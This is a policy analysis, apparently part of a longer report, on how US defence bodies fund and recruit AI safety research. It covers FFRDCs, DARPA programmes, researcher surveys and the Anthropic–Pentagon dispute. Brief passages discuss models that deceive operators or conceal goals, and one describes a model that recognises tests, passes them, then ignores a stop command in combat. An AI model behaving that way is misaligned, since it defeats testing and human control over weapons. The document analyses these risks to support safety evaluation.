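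### Who sets the tasks

An FFRDC's staff may judge independently, but its sponsor must approve the work. A researcher who is worried about deceptive AI can't start a large project on it with money intended for radar. Gallo reports that basic research fell from 38% of federally funded work at FFRDCs in 2007 to 21% in 2024, while applied research rose from 25% to 40%. Those figures include civilian laboratories for astronomy and energy, so they are only indirect evidence about defence.

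Scientists at contractor laboratories help to shape their sponsors' requests. A sponsor who has worked with a laboratory for twenty years may trust its staff when they say that a new problem matters. Some laboratories also have modest internal funds for projects that their own scientists propose. These funds are useful for starting unusual research, though a project that outgrows them still needs a sponsor.

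Congress limits the defence FFRDCs to 6,053 staff-years of work for the department. Of these, 1,148 go to centres that do policy studies and analysis, which leaves 4,905 for the other five FFRDCs. An alignment team of 20 full-time researchers would use 0.4% of the 4,905. But sponsors already ask for far more staff time than the ceiling allows, so the team would displace work that someone in the armed forces had requested.

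Work for other agencies does not count towards the ceiling, so the Commerce Department's CAISI could in principle pay Lincoln Laboratory to study alignment without using any of the Pentagon's allowance. The laboratory could accept only if the private sector lacked the same capability, which might be hard to show when AI companies employ so many interpretability researchers. It would be easier to show for work that needs military test data.

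Teams can also break up when a programme ends. University teams are especially vulnerable, because students graduate and research staff on short contracts look for other jobs. Contractor laboratories can keep paying their staff by moving them to other projects, but this does less to protect the research, because people who worked together on a backdoor detector may all be working on different subjects a year later.

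### Who can reuse the results

Other researchers may not be able to use the work behind a public paper. The Lincoln paper on devil's advocates carries a notice giving the government "unlimited rights", which let officials use, copy, change and release the work for any purpose. The public does not automatically get the same rights, and according to the notice, using the work without the government's authorisation may infringe copyright.

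The government often gets narrower rights to software when a company has paid for some of the development. It then usually gets "government purpose rights", which let it share the software with other contractors for government work but not for commercial use. This restriction normally lasts five years. If the company paid for all of the development, the government's rights are usually narrower still. A safety researcher outside government may then be able to read that a monitor works but not be able to run it.

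The laboratories publish their work under different terms. The Software Engineering Institute released its red-teaming paper under a licence that allows non-commercial reuse, and Argonne's paper is covered by a government plan for public access. These terms apply to the papers, and a project's code and data may have different ones. AI Forge requires permissive open-source licences for its results, and GovSignals tells applicants to disclose any existing intellectual property they plan to build on. Restrictions on reuse therefore depend partly on what the sponsor writes into the contract. However, some companies will not bring their best software to a project if they have to give it away.

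### When one organisation builds and evaluates

A laboratory that advises on a system, helps to build it and then tests it has a reason to overlook its own mistakes. The conflict can also be indirect. Suppose Lincoln Laboratory, which is part of MIT, evaluates software in a programme where an MIT professor leads one of the competing teams. A careful sponsor would choose a different evaluator or keep the two groups strictly apart.

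FFRDCs have to avoid such conflicts and disclose their affairs to their sponsors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in 2019 that all five of the department's study and analysis centres had suitable policies. But the review did not cover laboratories such as Lincoln, and suitable policies may not work well in practice. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon office in charge of the FFRDC programme had no yearly information on how well the centres performed. Without it, the office would have trouble judging whether a laboratory's safety evaluations were good, or whether two laboratories were doing the same ones.

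Ordinary companies face looser rules and can have stronger commercial interests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells AI testing services to governments and companies, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISSI. CAISSI is a civilian body, but defence agencies face the same problem when they hire a company to evaluate AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly; the best reached about 67%. Even when a model identified a question as one that might be dangerous, it usually answered.

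Scale built the test, ran it and published the scores, and it would like to build more such tests for the government. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. None of this shows that the scores are wrong. The government chose the subject, CAISSI worked with Scale's researchers, and a Scale executive said that officials should analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Scale keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are fair. The usual remedy is to let a second organisation with no stake in the scores see the questions and repeat some of the tests.

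### Intermediaries

DARPA's recent projects give a larger role to intermediary organisations. A defence contract involves accounting rules, security requirements and long negotiations, which an independent alignment researcher may lack the time or staff to handle. An intermediary can take on the main agreement with the government and offer researchers a simpler one.

Riverside Research, which also does research for defence and intelligence agencies, plays this part in AI Forge. It handles the paperwork and must approve each university's subcontractors, consultants and industry partners, but it does not choose the winning projects. If it did, it might favour universities it hoped to work with on its own contracts.

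The burden on universities is lighter but still considerable. Their administrators must sign a letter of endorsement, and their computer systems must meet basic federal security rules. Teams generally pay for their own travel to the event where they present their proposals. Even with the intermediary, a large university with experience of defence contracts will probably find this easier than a small one.

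AE Studio has more influence over the research in AICRAFT, because it both judges the applications and does most of the work. A researcher employed elsewhere needs their employer to allow a subcontract with AE Studio, but doesn't have to deal with DARPA directly. However, the researcher depends on the company's engineers to interpret the idea correctly, and on its contract for the right to publish. Prospective applicants asked who would own the results and what they would have to do before publishing them.

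AE Studio's engineers would presumably carry out any extension that the company recommends to DARPA, so the company has a financial reason to see promise in its pilots. DARPA can limit this problem by making the final decision itself, and could limit it further by asking an outside scientist to read the reports.

AI Forge excludes contractor laboratories. This leaves more of the money for university researchers, who might struggle to compete with a laboratory that has thousands of staff, but it also keeps out some useful experience. Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins both participate, yet their researchers cannot bring in a red-teaming specialist from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute or an engineer from Johns Hopkins's APL who has watched autonomous systems fail on a test range.

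## Why is it hard for defence bodies to recruit AI safety researchers?

Contractor laboratories can pay more than the civil service, but higher pay won't attract researchers who object to all military work. Surveys suggest that these researchers are a minority, and that many others would accept only some kinds of defence work. However, the main surveys date from 2019 to 2021, and none was designed to study AI safety researchers.

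### How many researchers object

The survey that most directly addresses willingness to work on defence projects comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at AI companies in six US metropolitan areas. They emailed 3,995 of them in spring 2020 and got 160 replies. Of the 140 who said how they felt about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense, 38% felt positive, 39% were neutral and 24% felt negative, by CSET's rounded figures. Only 7% felt extremely negative, according to a CSET commentary.

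In a pilot that asked 42 people about basic and applied research separately, respondents were more positive about basic research. Of 133 people asked what would make them more willing to take defence money, a majority chose funding for basic research only. Both results are encouraging for anyone trying to fund fundamental AI safety research.

A project's purpose also mattered a great deal. Each respondent read about one of five imaginary contracts that their employer might bid for. The groups were small, but 18 of 21 people were willing to work on predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief, compared with 8 of 19 for helping US soldiers in battle with augmented-reality headsets.

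Safety research doesn't fit neatly into either type. A study of why a weapon's target recogniser mislabels a bus could save the passengers' lives, but it could also make the weapon more useful, so a researcher who objects to the weapon may not regard the study as humanitarian.

Aiken and colleagues also asked for the most convincing reason to turn down a defence project, and 59% of those who answered wrote about causing harm. Some mentioned particular uses, such as autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The next most common answers were about constraints on research, including limits on publishing and a lack of control over a project's direction.

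A few researchers would refuse military funding even for basic research. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) urge colleagues to avoid military funding where they can, because they think basic research also draws universities into weapons development. They accept that junior researchers and foreign students may have less freedom to refuse.

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, asked people how comfortable they were with different uses of AI, instead of how willing they were to work on them. Its *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* surveyed software engineers at Silicon Valley companies and defence contractors, as well as graduates of leading computer science departments. The survey received 1,178 replies between December 2020 and April 2021 (ExecutiveGov, 2022). CSET later reported that 71% of the respondents were uncomfortable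 with AI that uses lethal force without supervision. Most were comfortable with many other uses, such as auditing accounts and helping in natural disasters.

People may be comfortable with a military use of AI without being willing to work on it. An engineer may be happy for the army to use AI in its accounts department but not want to build the software. Someone who is uncomfortable with autonomous weapons might still want to study how they fail.

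For the third survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. They ran it in autumn 2019, and 524 people replied. They asked whether respondents would support or oppose other researchers' work on three military or intelligence uses of AI. The share who strongly opposed it was 58% for lethal autonomous weapons, 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics.

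Nearly a third (31%) said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Some may not follow through. Resigning was among the least popular responses in the Georgetown survey, although none of its hypothetical contracts was for an autonomous weapon. People who disliked a project mostly said they would avoid working on it.

Researchers' attitudes to the armed forces in general may not extend to every defence body. On Zhang and colleagues' 0-to-3 trust scale, researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56. But most of those who rated DARPA in the Georgetown survey viewed it favourably, and the Navy's ratings were also fairly favourable. Ratings of the National Security Agency were slightly more negative than positive. Researchers may therefore be more receptive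 to a DARPA programme manager than to a recruiter from an intelligence agency.

### Why so few people replied

The response rates were 4% for the Georgetown survey, 1.1% for RAND's and 17% for Zhang and colleagues' survey of conference authors. (CSET's later comparison lists 164 replies and a rate of 1.4% for the Georgetown survey, which does not match the original paper.) Zhang and colleagues had some advantages, as they offered one respondent in ten a $250 gift card and contacted many academics, who answer surveys more often than company employees do.

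Aiken and colleagues suspected that the subject of their survey was putting people off, so they removed the words "defense" and "security" from some invitations. This made no clear difference, but the evidence is weak. Each pilot went to about 300 people and between 3% and 6% replied, so a few more replies would have changed the result. People who explained why they had declined gave reasons including lack of time and having no opinion. The survey also coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

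A low response rate leaves a lot of room for error if people's views affect whether they reply. If people who felt negative about defence work were half as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share of negative views behind Georgetown's 24% would be about 39%. If they were twice as likely to answer, perhaps because they wanted to complain, it would be about 14%. The survey can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

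Sponsorship may also affect who takes part in these studies. Two Pentagon offices funded the RAND study *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*, according to its data plan. Critics of the military might have been reluctant to take part, or keen to let the Pentagon know what they thought. Zhang and colleagues also received some funding from the Minerva Research Initiative, the Department of Defense's social science programme.

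Newer surveys have mostly covered people other than AI researchers. In a Gallup poll from spring 2025, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39% supported it, but support rose to 53% if another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) polled 1,541 registered voters, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 people who already work in national security. There seems to be no recent survey of whether AI researchers would work for the armed forces, although they have had many reasons to change their minds since 2021.

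### Project Maven

In 2017 the Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and hired Google to work on it. When Google's employees found out in 2018, thousands signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that the company "should not be in the business of war". Several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and ruled out AI for weapons.

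The work continued after the protest. Amazon and Microsoft took over the analysis of drone footage, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Microsoft's employees had less success that year when they asked the company not to bid for a large military cloud-computing contract, which it went on to win.

Among AI researchers in the survey of conference authors, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it. This fits the wider pattern in the surveys, because Maven was close to the battlefield and many people feared it would lead to deaths.

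Jack Shanahan, the general who directed Maven, said in 2020 that the outcome might have been different if the department had already had its ethical principles for AI. The Georgetown results support him only modestly. Two-thirds of the respondents who answered the question were not at all familiar with the principles, and more than half said the principles made no difference to their willingness. Almost all the others said they were now more willing.

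### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The next large protest began with a disagreement between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In July 2025 the department awarded AI contracts of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic wanted to rule out the use of its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use". In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to allow broader use or lose its contract.

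On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not comply. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that OpenAI would seek the same limits, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). More than 100 Google workers also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes two more letters. In one, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. That letter had almost 900 signatures by 10 March. In the other, labour unions and activist groups at Google, Amazon and Microsoft asked those companies to reject the Pentagon's demands and to be open about their contracts with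 immigration agencies.

Hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over it. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had received.

The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a designation the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. Anthropic sued, and more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting the company. They argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI.

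In April the protest moved on to classified military work, when hundreds of AI researchers at Google signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse to supply AI systems for it, according to the organisers quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The signatories argued that AI systems can centralise power and that they make mistakes.

The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in one of Anthropic's cases, finding that officials wanted to make an example of the company for criticising them. On 25 September, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had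 enough evidence that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the same court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

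The designation applies to a company's products, so a professor who turns down a defence grant faces no similar risk. But a researcher who wants to attach conditions to a grant might well wonder, after this case, how the department would react.

### What the signatures show

Many people at leading AI companies care enough about military uses of AI to sign the protest letters, but the letters don't show what share of employees agrees. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the letters.

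The signatures also don't show how many people would refuse to do safety research. The joint letter from Google and OpenAI employees was about surveillance and killing. Someone could sign it and still accept a DARPA grant to study why AI agents deceive their operators. Some signatories might even be good recruits, because one reason to keep AI models out of autonomous weapons is that they are unreliable. Shanahan, now retired, made this argument during the dispute and said that no large language model in its current form belongs in a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

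The April letter is more informative for defence recruiters, because its signatories were AI researchers who objected to classified military work in general. But they were asking Google not to supply its systems for secret missions. Some of them might feel differently about a secret study of whether those systems are safe.

The brief that Dean and others filed is the weakest evidence that researchers are reluctant to do defence work. People who want the United States to lead in AI, and who think blacklisting Anthropic will make that less likely, may be quite willing to work with the armed forces.

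### Pay and interesting work

Many researchers with no ethical objections to defence work still have better-paid offers elsewhere. The main US federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much. Contractor laboratories aren't bound by the federal scale, but they don't have the revenue of an AI company.

The surveys can't show how much pay matters compared with ethics. One respondent to the Georgetown survey wrote in "pays less" as a downside of defence work, which suggests that salary was not one of the listed answers.

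According to CSET's commentary, the department has traditionally competed with higher salaries elsewhere by offering hard and unusual problems. The Georgetown respondents chose interesting problems more often than any other benefit of defence work. Some mentioned research with no immediate commercial use, which companies might not support.

This advantage is smaller in AI safety. Someone who wants to study interpretability or deceptive behaviour can do so at an AI company, for much higher pay and with access to the newest models. Defence bodies have more to offer people interested in problems that companies rarely see, such as how an autonomous vehicle behaves when an enemy is jamming its sensors.

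Differences in culture may also put people off. RAND's *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* notes that people often blame culture for the military's shortage of AI talent, although no one had tested the idea before. Paperwork, a more concrete complaint, was one of the downsides Georgetown's respondents chose most often.

### Clearance and citizenship

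The background investigation for a US security clearance can take many months, and applicants must be US citizens, with rare exceptions. The delay is a particular problem in AI because the model a researcher planned to study may be out of date before the clearance arrives.

Security clearances seem to bother the people who are otherwise most willing to take defence work. In the Georgetown survey, respondents with positive views often complained about clearances and under-resourced projects, while only about one in 17 of those with negative views did. Faster clearances would therefore remove an obstacle for people already interested, but would probably persuade few people who object to defence work.

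A simple calculation shows how objections and citizenship combine. Suppose that 1,000 researchers resemble the Georgetown respondents. Removing the 24% with negative views leaves 760. Of the Georgetown respondents who gave their citizenship, 19% were not US citizens, and removing the same share of the 760 leaves about 616:

1,000 × 0.76 × 0.81 ≈ 616

This assumes that non-citizens are as likely as citizens to have negative views, which may not be true. Aiken and colleagues found that citizens were slightly more likely to be positive and that non-citizens tended to be neutral, but too few non-citizens replied to be sure. If no non-citizen had a negative view, all 190 non-citizens would be among the 760, and excluding them would leave 570.

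| Who counts as a possible recruit | Left from 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Anyone without a negative view | 760 |
| Citizens without a negative view, assuming independence | 616 |
| Citizens without a negative view, if no non-citizen has one | 570 |
| Citizens with a positive view, assuming independence | 308 |

Neutral people may never apply (see the last row). All four numbers are also approximate. With 140 answers, the margin of error on the 24% is about seven percentage points either way, which doesn't account for any difference between the people who replied and those who didn't.

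Many unclassified grants do not require citizenship, so the 760 is a better guide for those. AI Forge requires citizenship for project leaders but not for the rest of the team, so it falls somewhere in between.

Foreign researchers may still worry about the checks on their connections abroad. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had two people to oversee the vetting of 27,000 research awards and now plans to use software to screen academics. Writing a paper with a scientist in China does not by itself disqualify a researcher. But some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges. AI safety researchers often work with colleagues in other countries, including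 China, so some may prefer a civilian grant to the risk of being wrongly flagged.

### Publishing, models and turnover

Researchers can usually publish unclassified fundamental research that a defence body has paid for, but not classified work. Limits on publishing were a common complaint in the Georgetown survey, yet relatively few respondents said that looser limits would make them more willing to take part. The respondents all worked for companies, where many people seldom publish. A university researcher who needs papers to get a permanent job would probably care more.

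AI researchers don't all expect complete openness. In the survey of conference authors, 84% thought that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. A majority (59%) supported discussing the ethical implications of risky work before publishing it. Researchers might accept some review by a defence sponsor if they trusted the sponsor's reasons. A review to protect military secrets is harder to accept, because the author may not learn what the problem was.

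Access to models and computing power was once a reason to work with the military. In a 2020 Georgetown survey, most of those who answered a question about it saw access to unique resources as a benefit of defence projects. The most capable AI models now belong to companies, and DARPA has to ask those companies for access on behalf of the universities in AI Forge. If the Pentagon keeps Claude out of its supply chain because of the dispute with Anthropic, defence laboratories may find it hard to study one of the leading families of models, even to look for dangers.

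Defence bodies also have to replace people who leave. DARPA's programme managers serve short terms, so the agency must keep finding new ones.

### What is known about safety researchers

Almost none of this evidence is about AI safety researchers. Aiken and colleagues selected people by skills such as machine learning and computer vision, and RAND surveyed software engineers in general. Either group could have included some safety researchers, but the results do not show what those researchers thought.

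The survey of conference authors by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to showing how AI safety researchers view military work. It defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Of the respondents, 68% wanted the field to have a higher priority, and 15% called themselves "very familiar" with it, a category meant for people who had worked on it. However, the survey mainly breaks down opinions on military work by workplace and place of undergraduate study, not by experience of safety research.

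The 15% figure suggests that a shortage of expertise could matter more than ethical objections. If only 15% of the 616 citizens in the earlier example had worked on AI safety, about 92 candidates would be left. This is only a rough illustration, because it combines two very different samples and the field has grown since 2019.

Safety researchers might be more or less willing than other AI researchers to work with defence bodies. Just over 40% of Georgetown's respondents said that a stronger commitment to safety and security from the department would make them more willing to work with it, and nearly half saw the chance to influence the department as a benefit. Both findings seem to favour safety projects. But people who chose safety research because they fear powerful AI may be especially reluctant to help an army use it.

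AI safety researchers' response to DARPA's recent programmes doesn't settle the question. AICRAFT's call for applications started an argument among them, and the universities that answered DARPA's request for information about AI Forge made no commitment by doing so. Neither programme seems to have published figures on how many safety researchers considered applying and decided not to.

### Ways to recruit more of them

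The table shows which barriers four common remedies address.

| Remedy | Pay | Clearance | Citizenship | Ethical objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special hiring authority | Helps somewhat | No help | No help | No help |
| Fixed-term post | Makes a pay cut temporary | No help, and delays matter more | No help | Little help |
| Unclassified grant | Researcher keeps a university salary | Not needed | Often not required | Helps those who accept basic research |
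| Part-time subcontract | Researcher keeps a main job | Not needed if unclassified | Depends on the terms | Helps those who want a limited role |

US law lets DARPA hire scientists and engineers outside the usual civil service procedures for up to four years, which it can extend by two. This helps it recruit people who would not wait through an ordinary federal hiring process. DARPA can't match the pay at a leading AI company, so this hiring power works best for people who want the job for other reasons, such as the chance to direct millions of dollars of research.

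A fixed-term post requires less commitment than a permanent one. A professor can spend two or three years at an agency and then return to a university with a better idea of what military users need. But delays take up more of a short post, and someone who waits eight months for a clearance loses a third of a two-year appointment. Recruits from AI companies can bring recent knowledge of frontier models, but they may have to stay out of decisions that affect their former employers.

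Unclassified grants fit the survey evidence best. They suit people who prefer basic research, involve no wait for a clearance and are often open to non-citizens. The main drawback is that the researchers cannot see classified records of how military systems fail, which may be the most useful thing a defence body has to offer them. One solution is for an outside team to develop a method on public data and a few cleared employees to test it on classified data. The outside team could then learn whether the method worked, though not exactly why.

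Part-time subcontracts require the least commitment from researchers. AICRAFT needed only a few hours of each researcher's time, which someone with a full-time job could manage if their employer agreed. It may also appeal to people who are unsure about defence work and want to try it first. But a researcher who spends a few hours on a project won't learn much about how the armed forces use AI, and a stipend as small as AICRAFT's is unlikely to attract anyone who isn't already interested.

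Defence officials have also tried to win people over by explaining themselves better. CSET's commentary recommends that the department talk more about systems that help people than about systems that replace them. RAND's researchers recommended more contact between engineers and military staff, according to iHLS's *AI for Military Uses*. Georgetown's respondents were more positive if they knew more about the department or had worked on its projects, which seems to support this approach. But people who already like the armed forces are more likely to take defence jobs, so their familiarity may result from their attitude rather than cause it.

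When a defence body funds research through grants and subcontracts, most of the expertise stays outside government. It still needs some safety specialists of its own to choose the projects and judge the quality of the results, and low pay and slow clearances matter most for these specialists.

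## Does military sponsorship change what gets studied?

Researchers adapt their ideas to what they think a defence body wants before its specialists choose among the proposals. If a professor wants to study how a language model might come to conceal its goals, an agency could change the project a good deal without telling the professor what to conclude.

If the agency's call covers only models that deceive their operators, the professor will probably drop the part about models that deceive the public. If teams have to protect "mission integrity" under the call, they may count an agent that abandons its task as a failure, even when stopping was the safest thing to do. Scoring teams on how many deceptive answers they catch would favour detectors over explanations, as a strict milestone would. Some of the professor's colleagues will not apply because they object to military money. If they are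 also the people most worried about governments misusing AI, fewer funded projects will address that misuse.

These effects are plausible but hard to demonstrate, because nobody sees the proposals that the same people would have written for another sponsor. There is some historical evidence for the effect of scoring. Widder and colleagues cite earlier research, co-written by two of them, on how computer scientists came to study language. It found that the field changed course when the US Department of Defense moved from "patient" funding to a culture of benchmarks.

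### What the funding calls ask for

Widder and colleagues looked for military influence in the funding calls. They started with 46,175 documents from the US government's public grants database, kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense, and then kept the 7,187 of those that were PDFs. The calls date from late 2007 to late 2023. The researchers used software to make the collection searchable, group successive versions of the same call and sort passages into 40 topics, then chose documents to read closely. They call their analyses "indicative" and do not estimate what share of calls has any given feature.

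They followed three programmes over time, all of which the department classes as basic research. They call one recurring pattern the "one small problem" caveat. In a funding call, the sponsor praises a method, points to an obstacle to using it in realistic conditions and offers money to remove that obstacle. In a 2021 call, for example, the sponsor credits reinforcement learning with dramatic success at games such as chess and Go, but doubts that it applies to problems of practical interest. Applicants can choose how to tackle the obstacle the sponsor has selected.

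The most interesting change for AI safety is in how the calls treated deep learning. In 2017 and 2018 they cited its "crippling fragility", and several barred applicants from using it. From about 2020 they listed much the same faults but presented AI as inevitable. Fragility, previously a reason to avoid deep learning, became a reason to fund more research on it. This benefits people who study fragility, but it assumes that the armed forces will use the technology.

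A funding topic can also keep its name while its research goals change. In 2016 the neuroscience topic of the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship covered ways to help soldiers cope with sleep loss and too much data, and brain-machine interfaces that might help them recover from brain injuries. In later years the organisers wanted brain research that would inspire new kinds of AI, and interfaces that would connect soldiers to AI systems.

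Academics also influence what the agencies fund. Techniques tended to appear in the funding calls soon after they became popular in universities, which is why Widder and colleagues describe a "mutual enlistment" of agencies and academics. This makes it difficult to say which group is setting the direction of research.

The study's main weakness is its lack of a comparison group. Widder and colleagues left out nearly 37,000 documents from other agencies, which might have shown whether civilian funding calls changed in the same way over the same years. AI spread through most of science in that period, whether or not the Pentagon funded the work. They also read calls rather than awards, so they can't show whether academics think about military uses once they have the money. They suggest studying the contracts.

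### Borrowed words

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean taking terms from safety engineering and giving them weaker meanings. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

Safety engineers start from a decision about how much risk people will accept, then gather evidence that a system stays below that level. Khlaaf and Myers West trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later pioneered the analysis of nuclear risks. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also thought that in a democracy experts should only estimate the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept.

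| Term | Meaning in safety engineering | Use in AI that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing a system from harming people, the environment or critical assets | Alignment, or limits on dangerous capabilities |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use | A source of safety targets, or one safeguard among several |
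| Red-teaming | A realistic staged attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond | Probing a model for harmful outputs |
| Evaluation | Tests against the requirements of one application | General benchmarks that are supposed to show broad ability |

The older terms come with numbers. Engineers use "safety integrity levels", and a safety function at level 3 may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 1,000 of the times it is needed. Suppose a drone's stop command has to meet the looser of those limits. If it really failed once in 1,000 times, the chance of 3,000 trials without a failure would be

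0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so testers who see 3,000 clean trials can be about 95% confident that the command is at least that reliable. By contrast, a promise that a model will not "strategically undermine" its developers' safety measures has no number attached, and the developers have not defined "undermine".

Khlaaf and Myers West also give an example of what general tests miss. Israeli forces used an algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from signals at nearby cell towers. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. No benchmark of general ability would reveal that mistake, but a safety engineer who asked how the estimate could go wrong might well have found it.

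The argument implies that defence sponsors should pay to test particular systems in the conditions where troops will use them, and should not accept alignment work as a substitute for those tests. An officer who hears that a model has a "safety case" may assume that it has had the same examination as a missile. Khlaaf and Myers West go further and say that no standard method can assess "general" safety. If they are right, much fundamental AI safety research can't establish that any system is safe, because it aims at results that apply to more than one weapon.

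Khlaaf and Myers West are persuasive about the words but less so about alignment, which they dismiss as concerning a system's intent rather than its hazards. The calculation for the stop command only works if the drone behaves in trials as it would in combat. A model that can distinguish a test from combat might pass all 3,000 trials and then fail to obey the command in combat. Testers can't trust the count without knowing something about the goals the model has learned, and finding that out is alignment research. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that nobody should deploy a system whose tests can't be trusted. That seems right, but someone still has to identify those systems.

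A position in between is possible. Khlaaf and Myers West object that a 2025 proposal by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, meant to make general safety arguments for AI easier to verify, contains no concrete risk thresholds and lets "AI advisors" judge what is acceptable. A sponsor could fix both problems by setting the thresholds itself, with some public scrutiny.

It is harder to show that borrowed vocabulary has lowered military standards. The paper's main US example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence. The task force chose to evaluate general capabilities and was then replaced by a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This fits the paper's argument, but the department may simply have been in a hurry.

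### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made speed official policy in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memo dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

This sentence may be a judgement on AI alignment, but it could also be about offices that have not finished coordinating with each other, because the memo does not define "alignment" and Hegseth elsewhere uses the word for agreement between policies. The memo is clearer about testing. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient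 AI Development* reports a speech from the same month as the memo, in which Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

The memo also calls for the newest commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. At 100 trials a day, the 3,000 trials of one stop command would take all 30 days. Test flights often can't run much faster than that, although software tests can.

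The department will judge its AI projects by how fast they deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Usage and mission effect will largely decide future funding, and a team that finds a model unfit for use will lower the usage figure. These measures don't apply directly to a university with a DARPA grant, but fundamental research faces indirect pressure from what the rest of the department will want to do with the results.

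The White House memorandum of June 2026 is more favourable to safety research, since it makes assurance one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) complain in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that it doesn't name an office responsible for assurance or direct any money to it. This is a little harsh, because the White House gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI, but they are right about the money. They also point out that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations under the January strategy, so removing barriers had not yet produced the promised speed.

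The department is short of people to do the checking. Its Responsible AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises a review by GAO, the congressional auditor. Officials blamed other priorities. The gap in meetings began more than a year before Hegseth's memo, so the memo did not cause it. The department has accepted GAO's recommendations on both problems.

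### The dispute over AICRAFT

In early 2026, AE Studio advertised AICRAFT, DARPA's small project to test alignment researchers' ideas, on a forum for AI safety researchers. A reader who was strongly against war replied that the advertisement did not belong there, arguing that armed forces build dangerous systems on purpose, so helping them to align AI means helping them to build more dangerous AI. The reader compared the call to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference, and wanted AI systems to have firm moral principles of their own, including peace and respect for the law.

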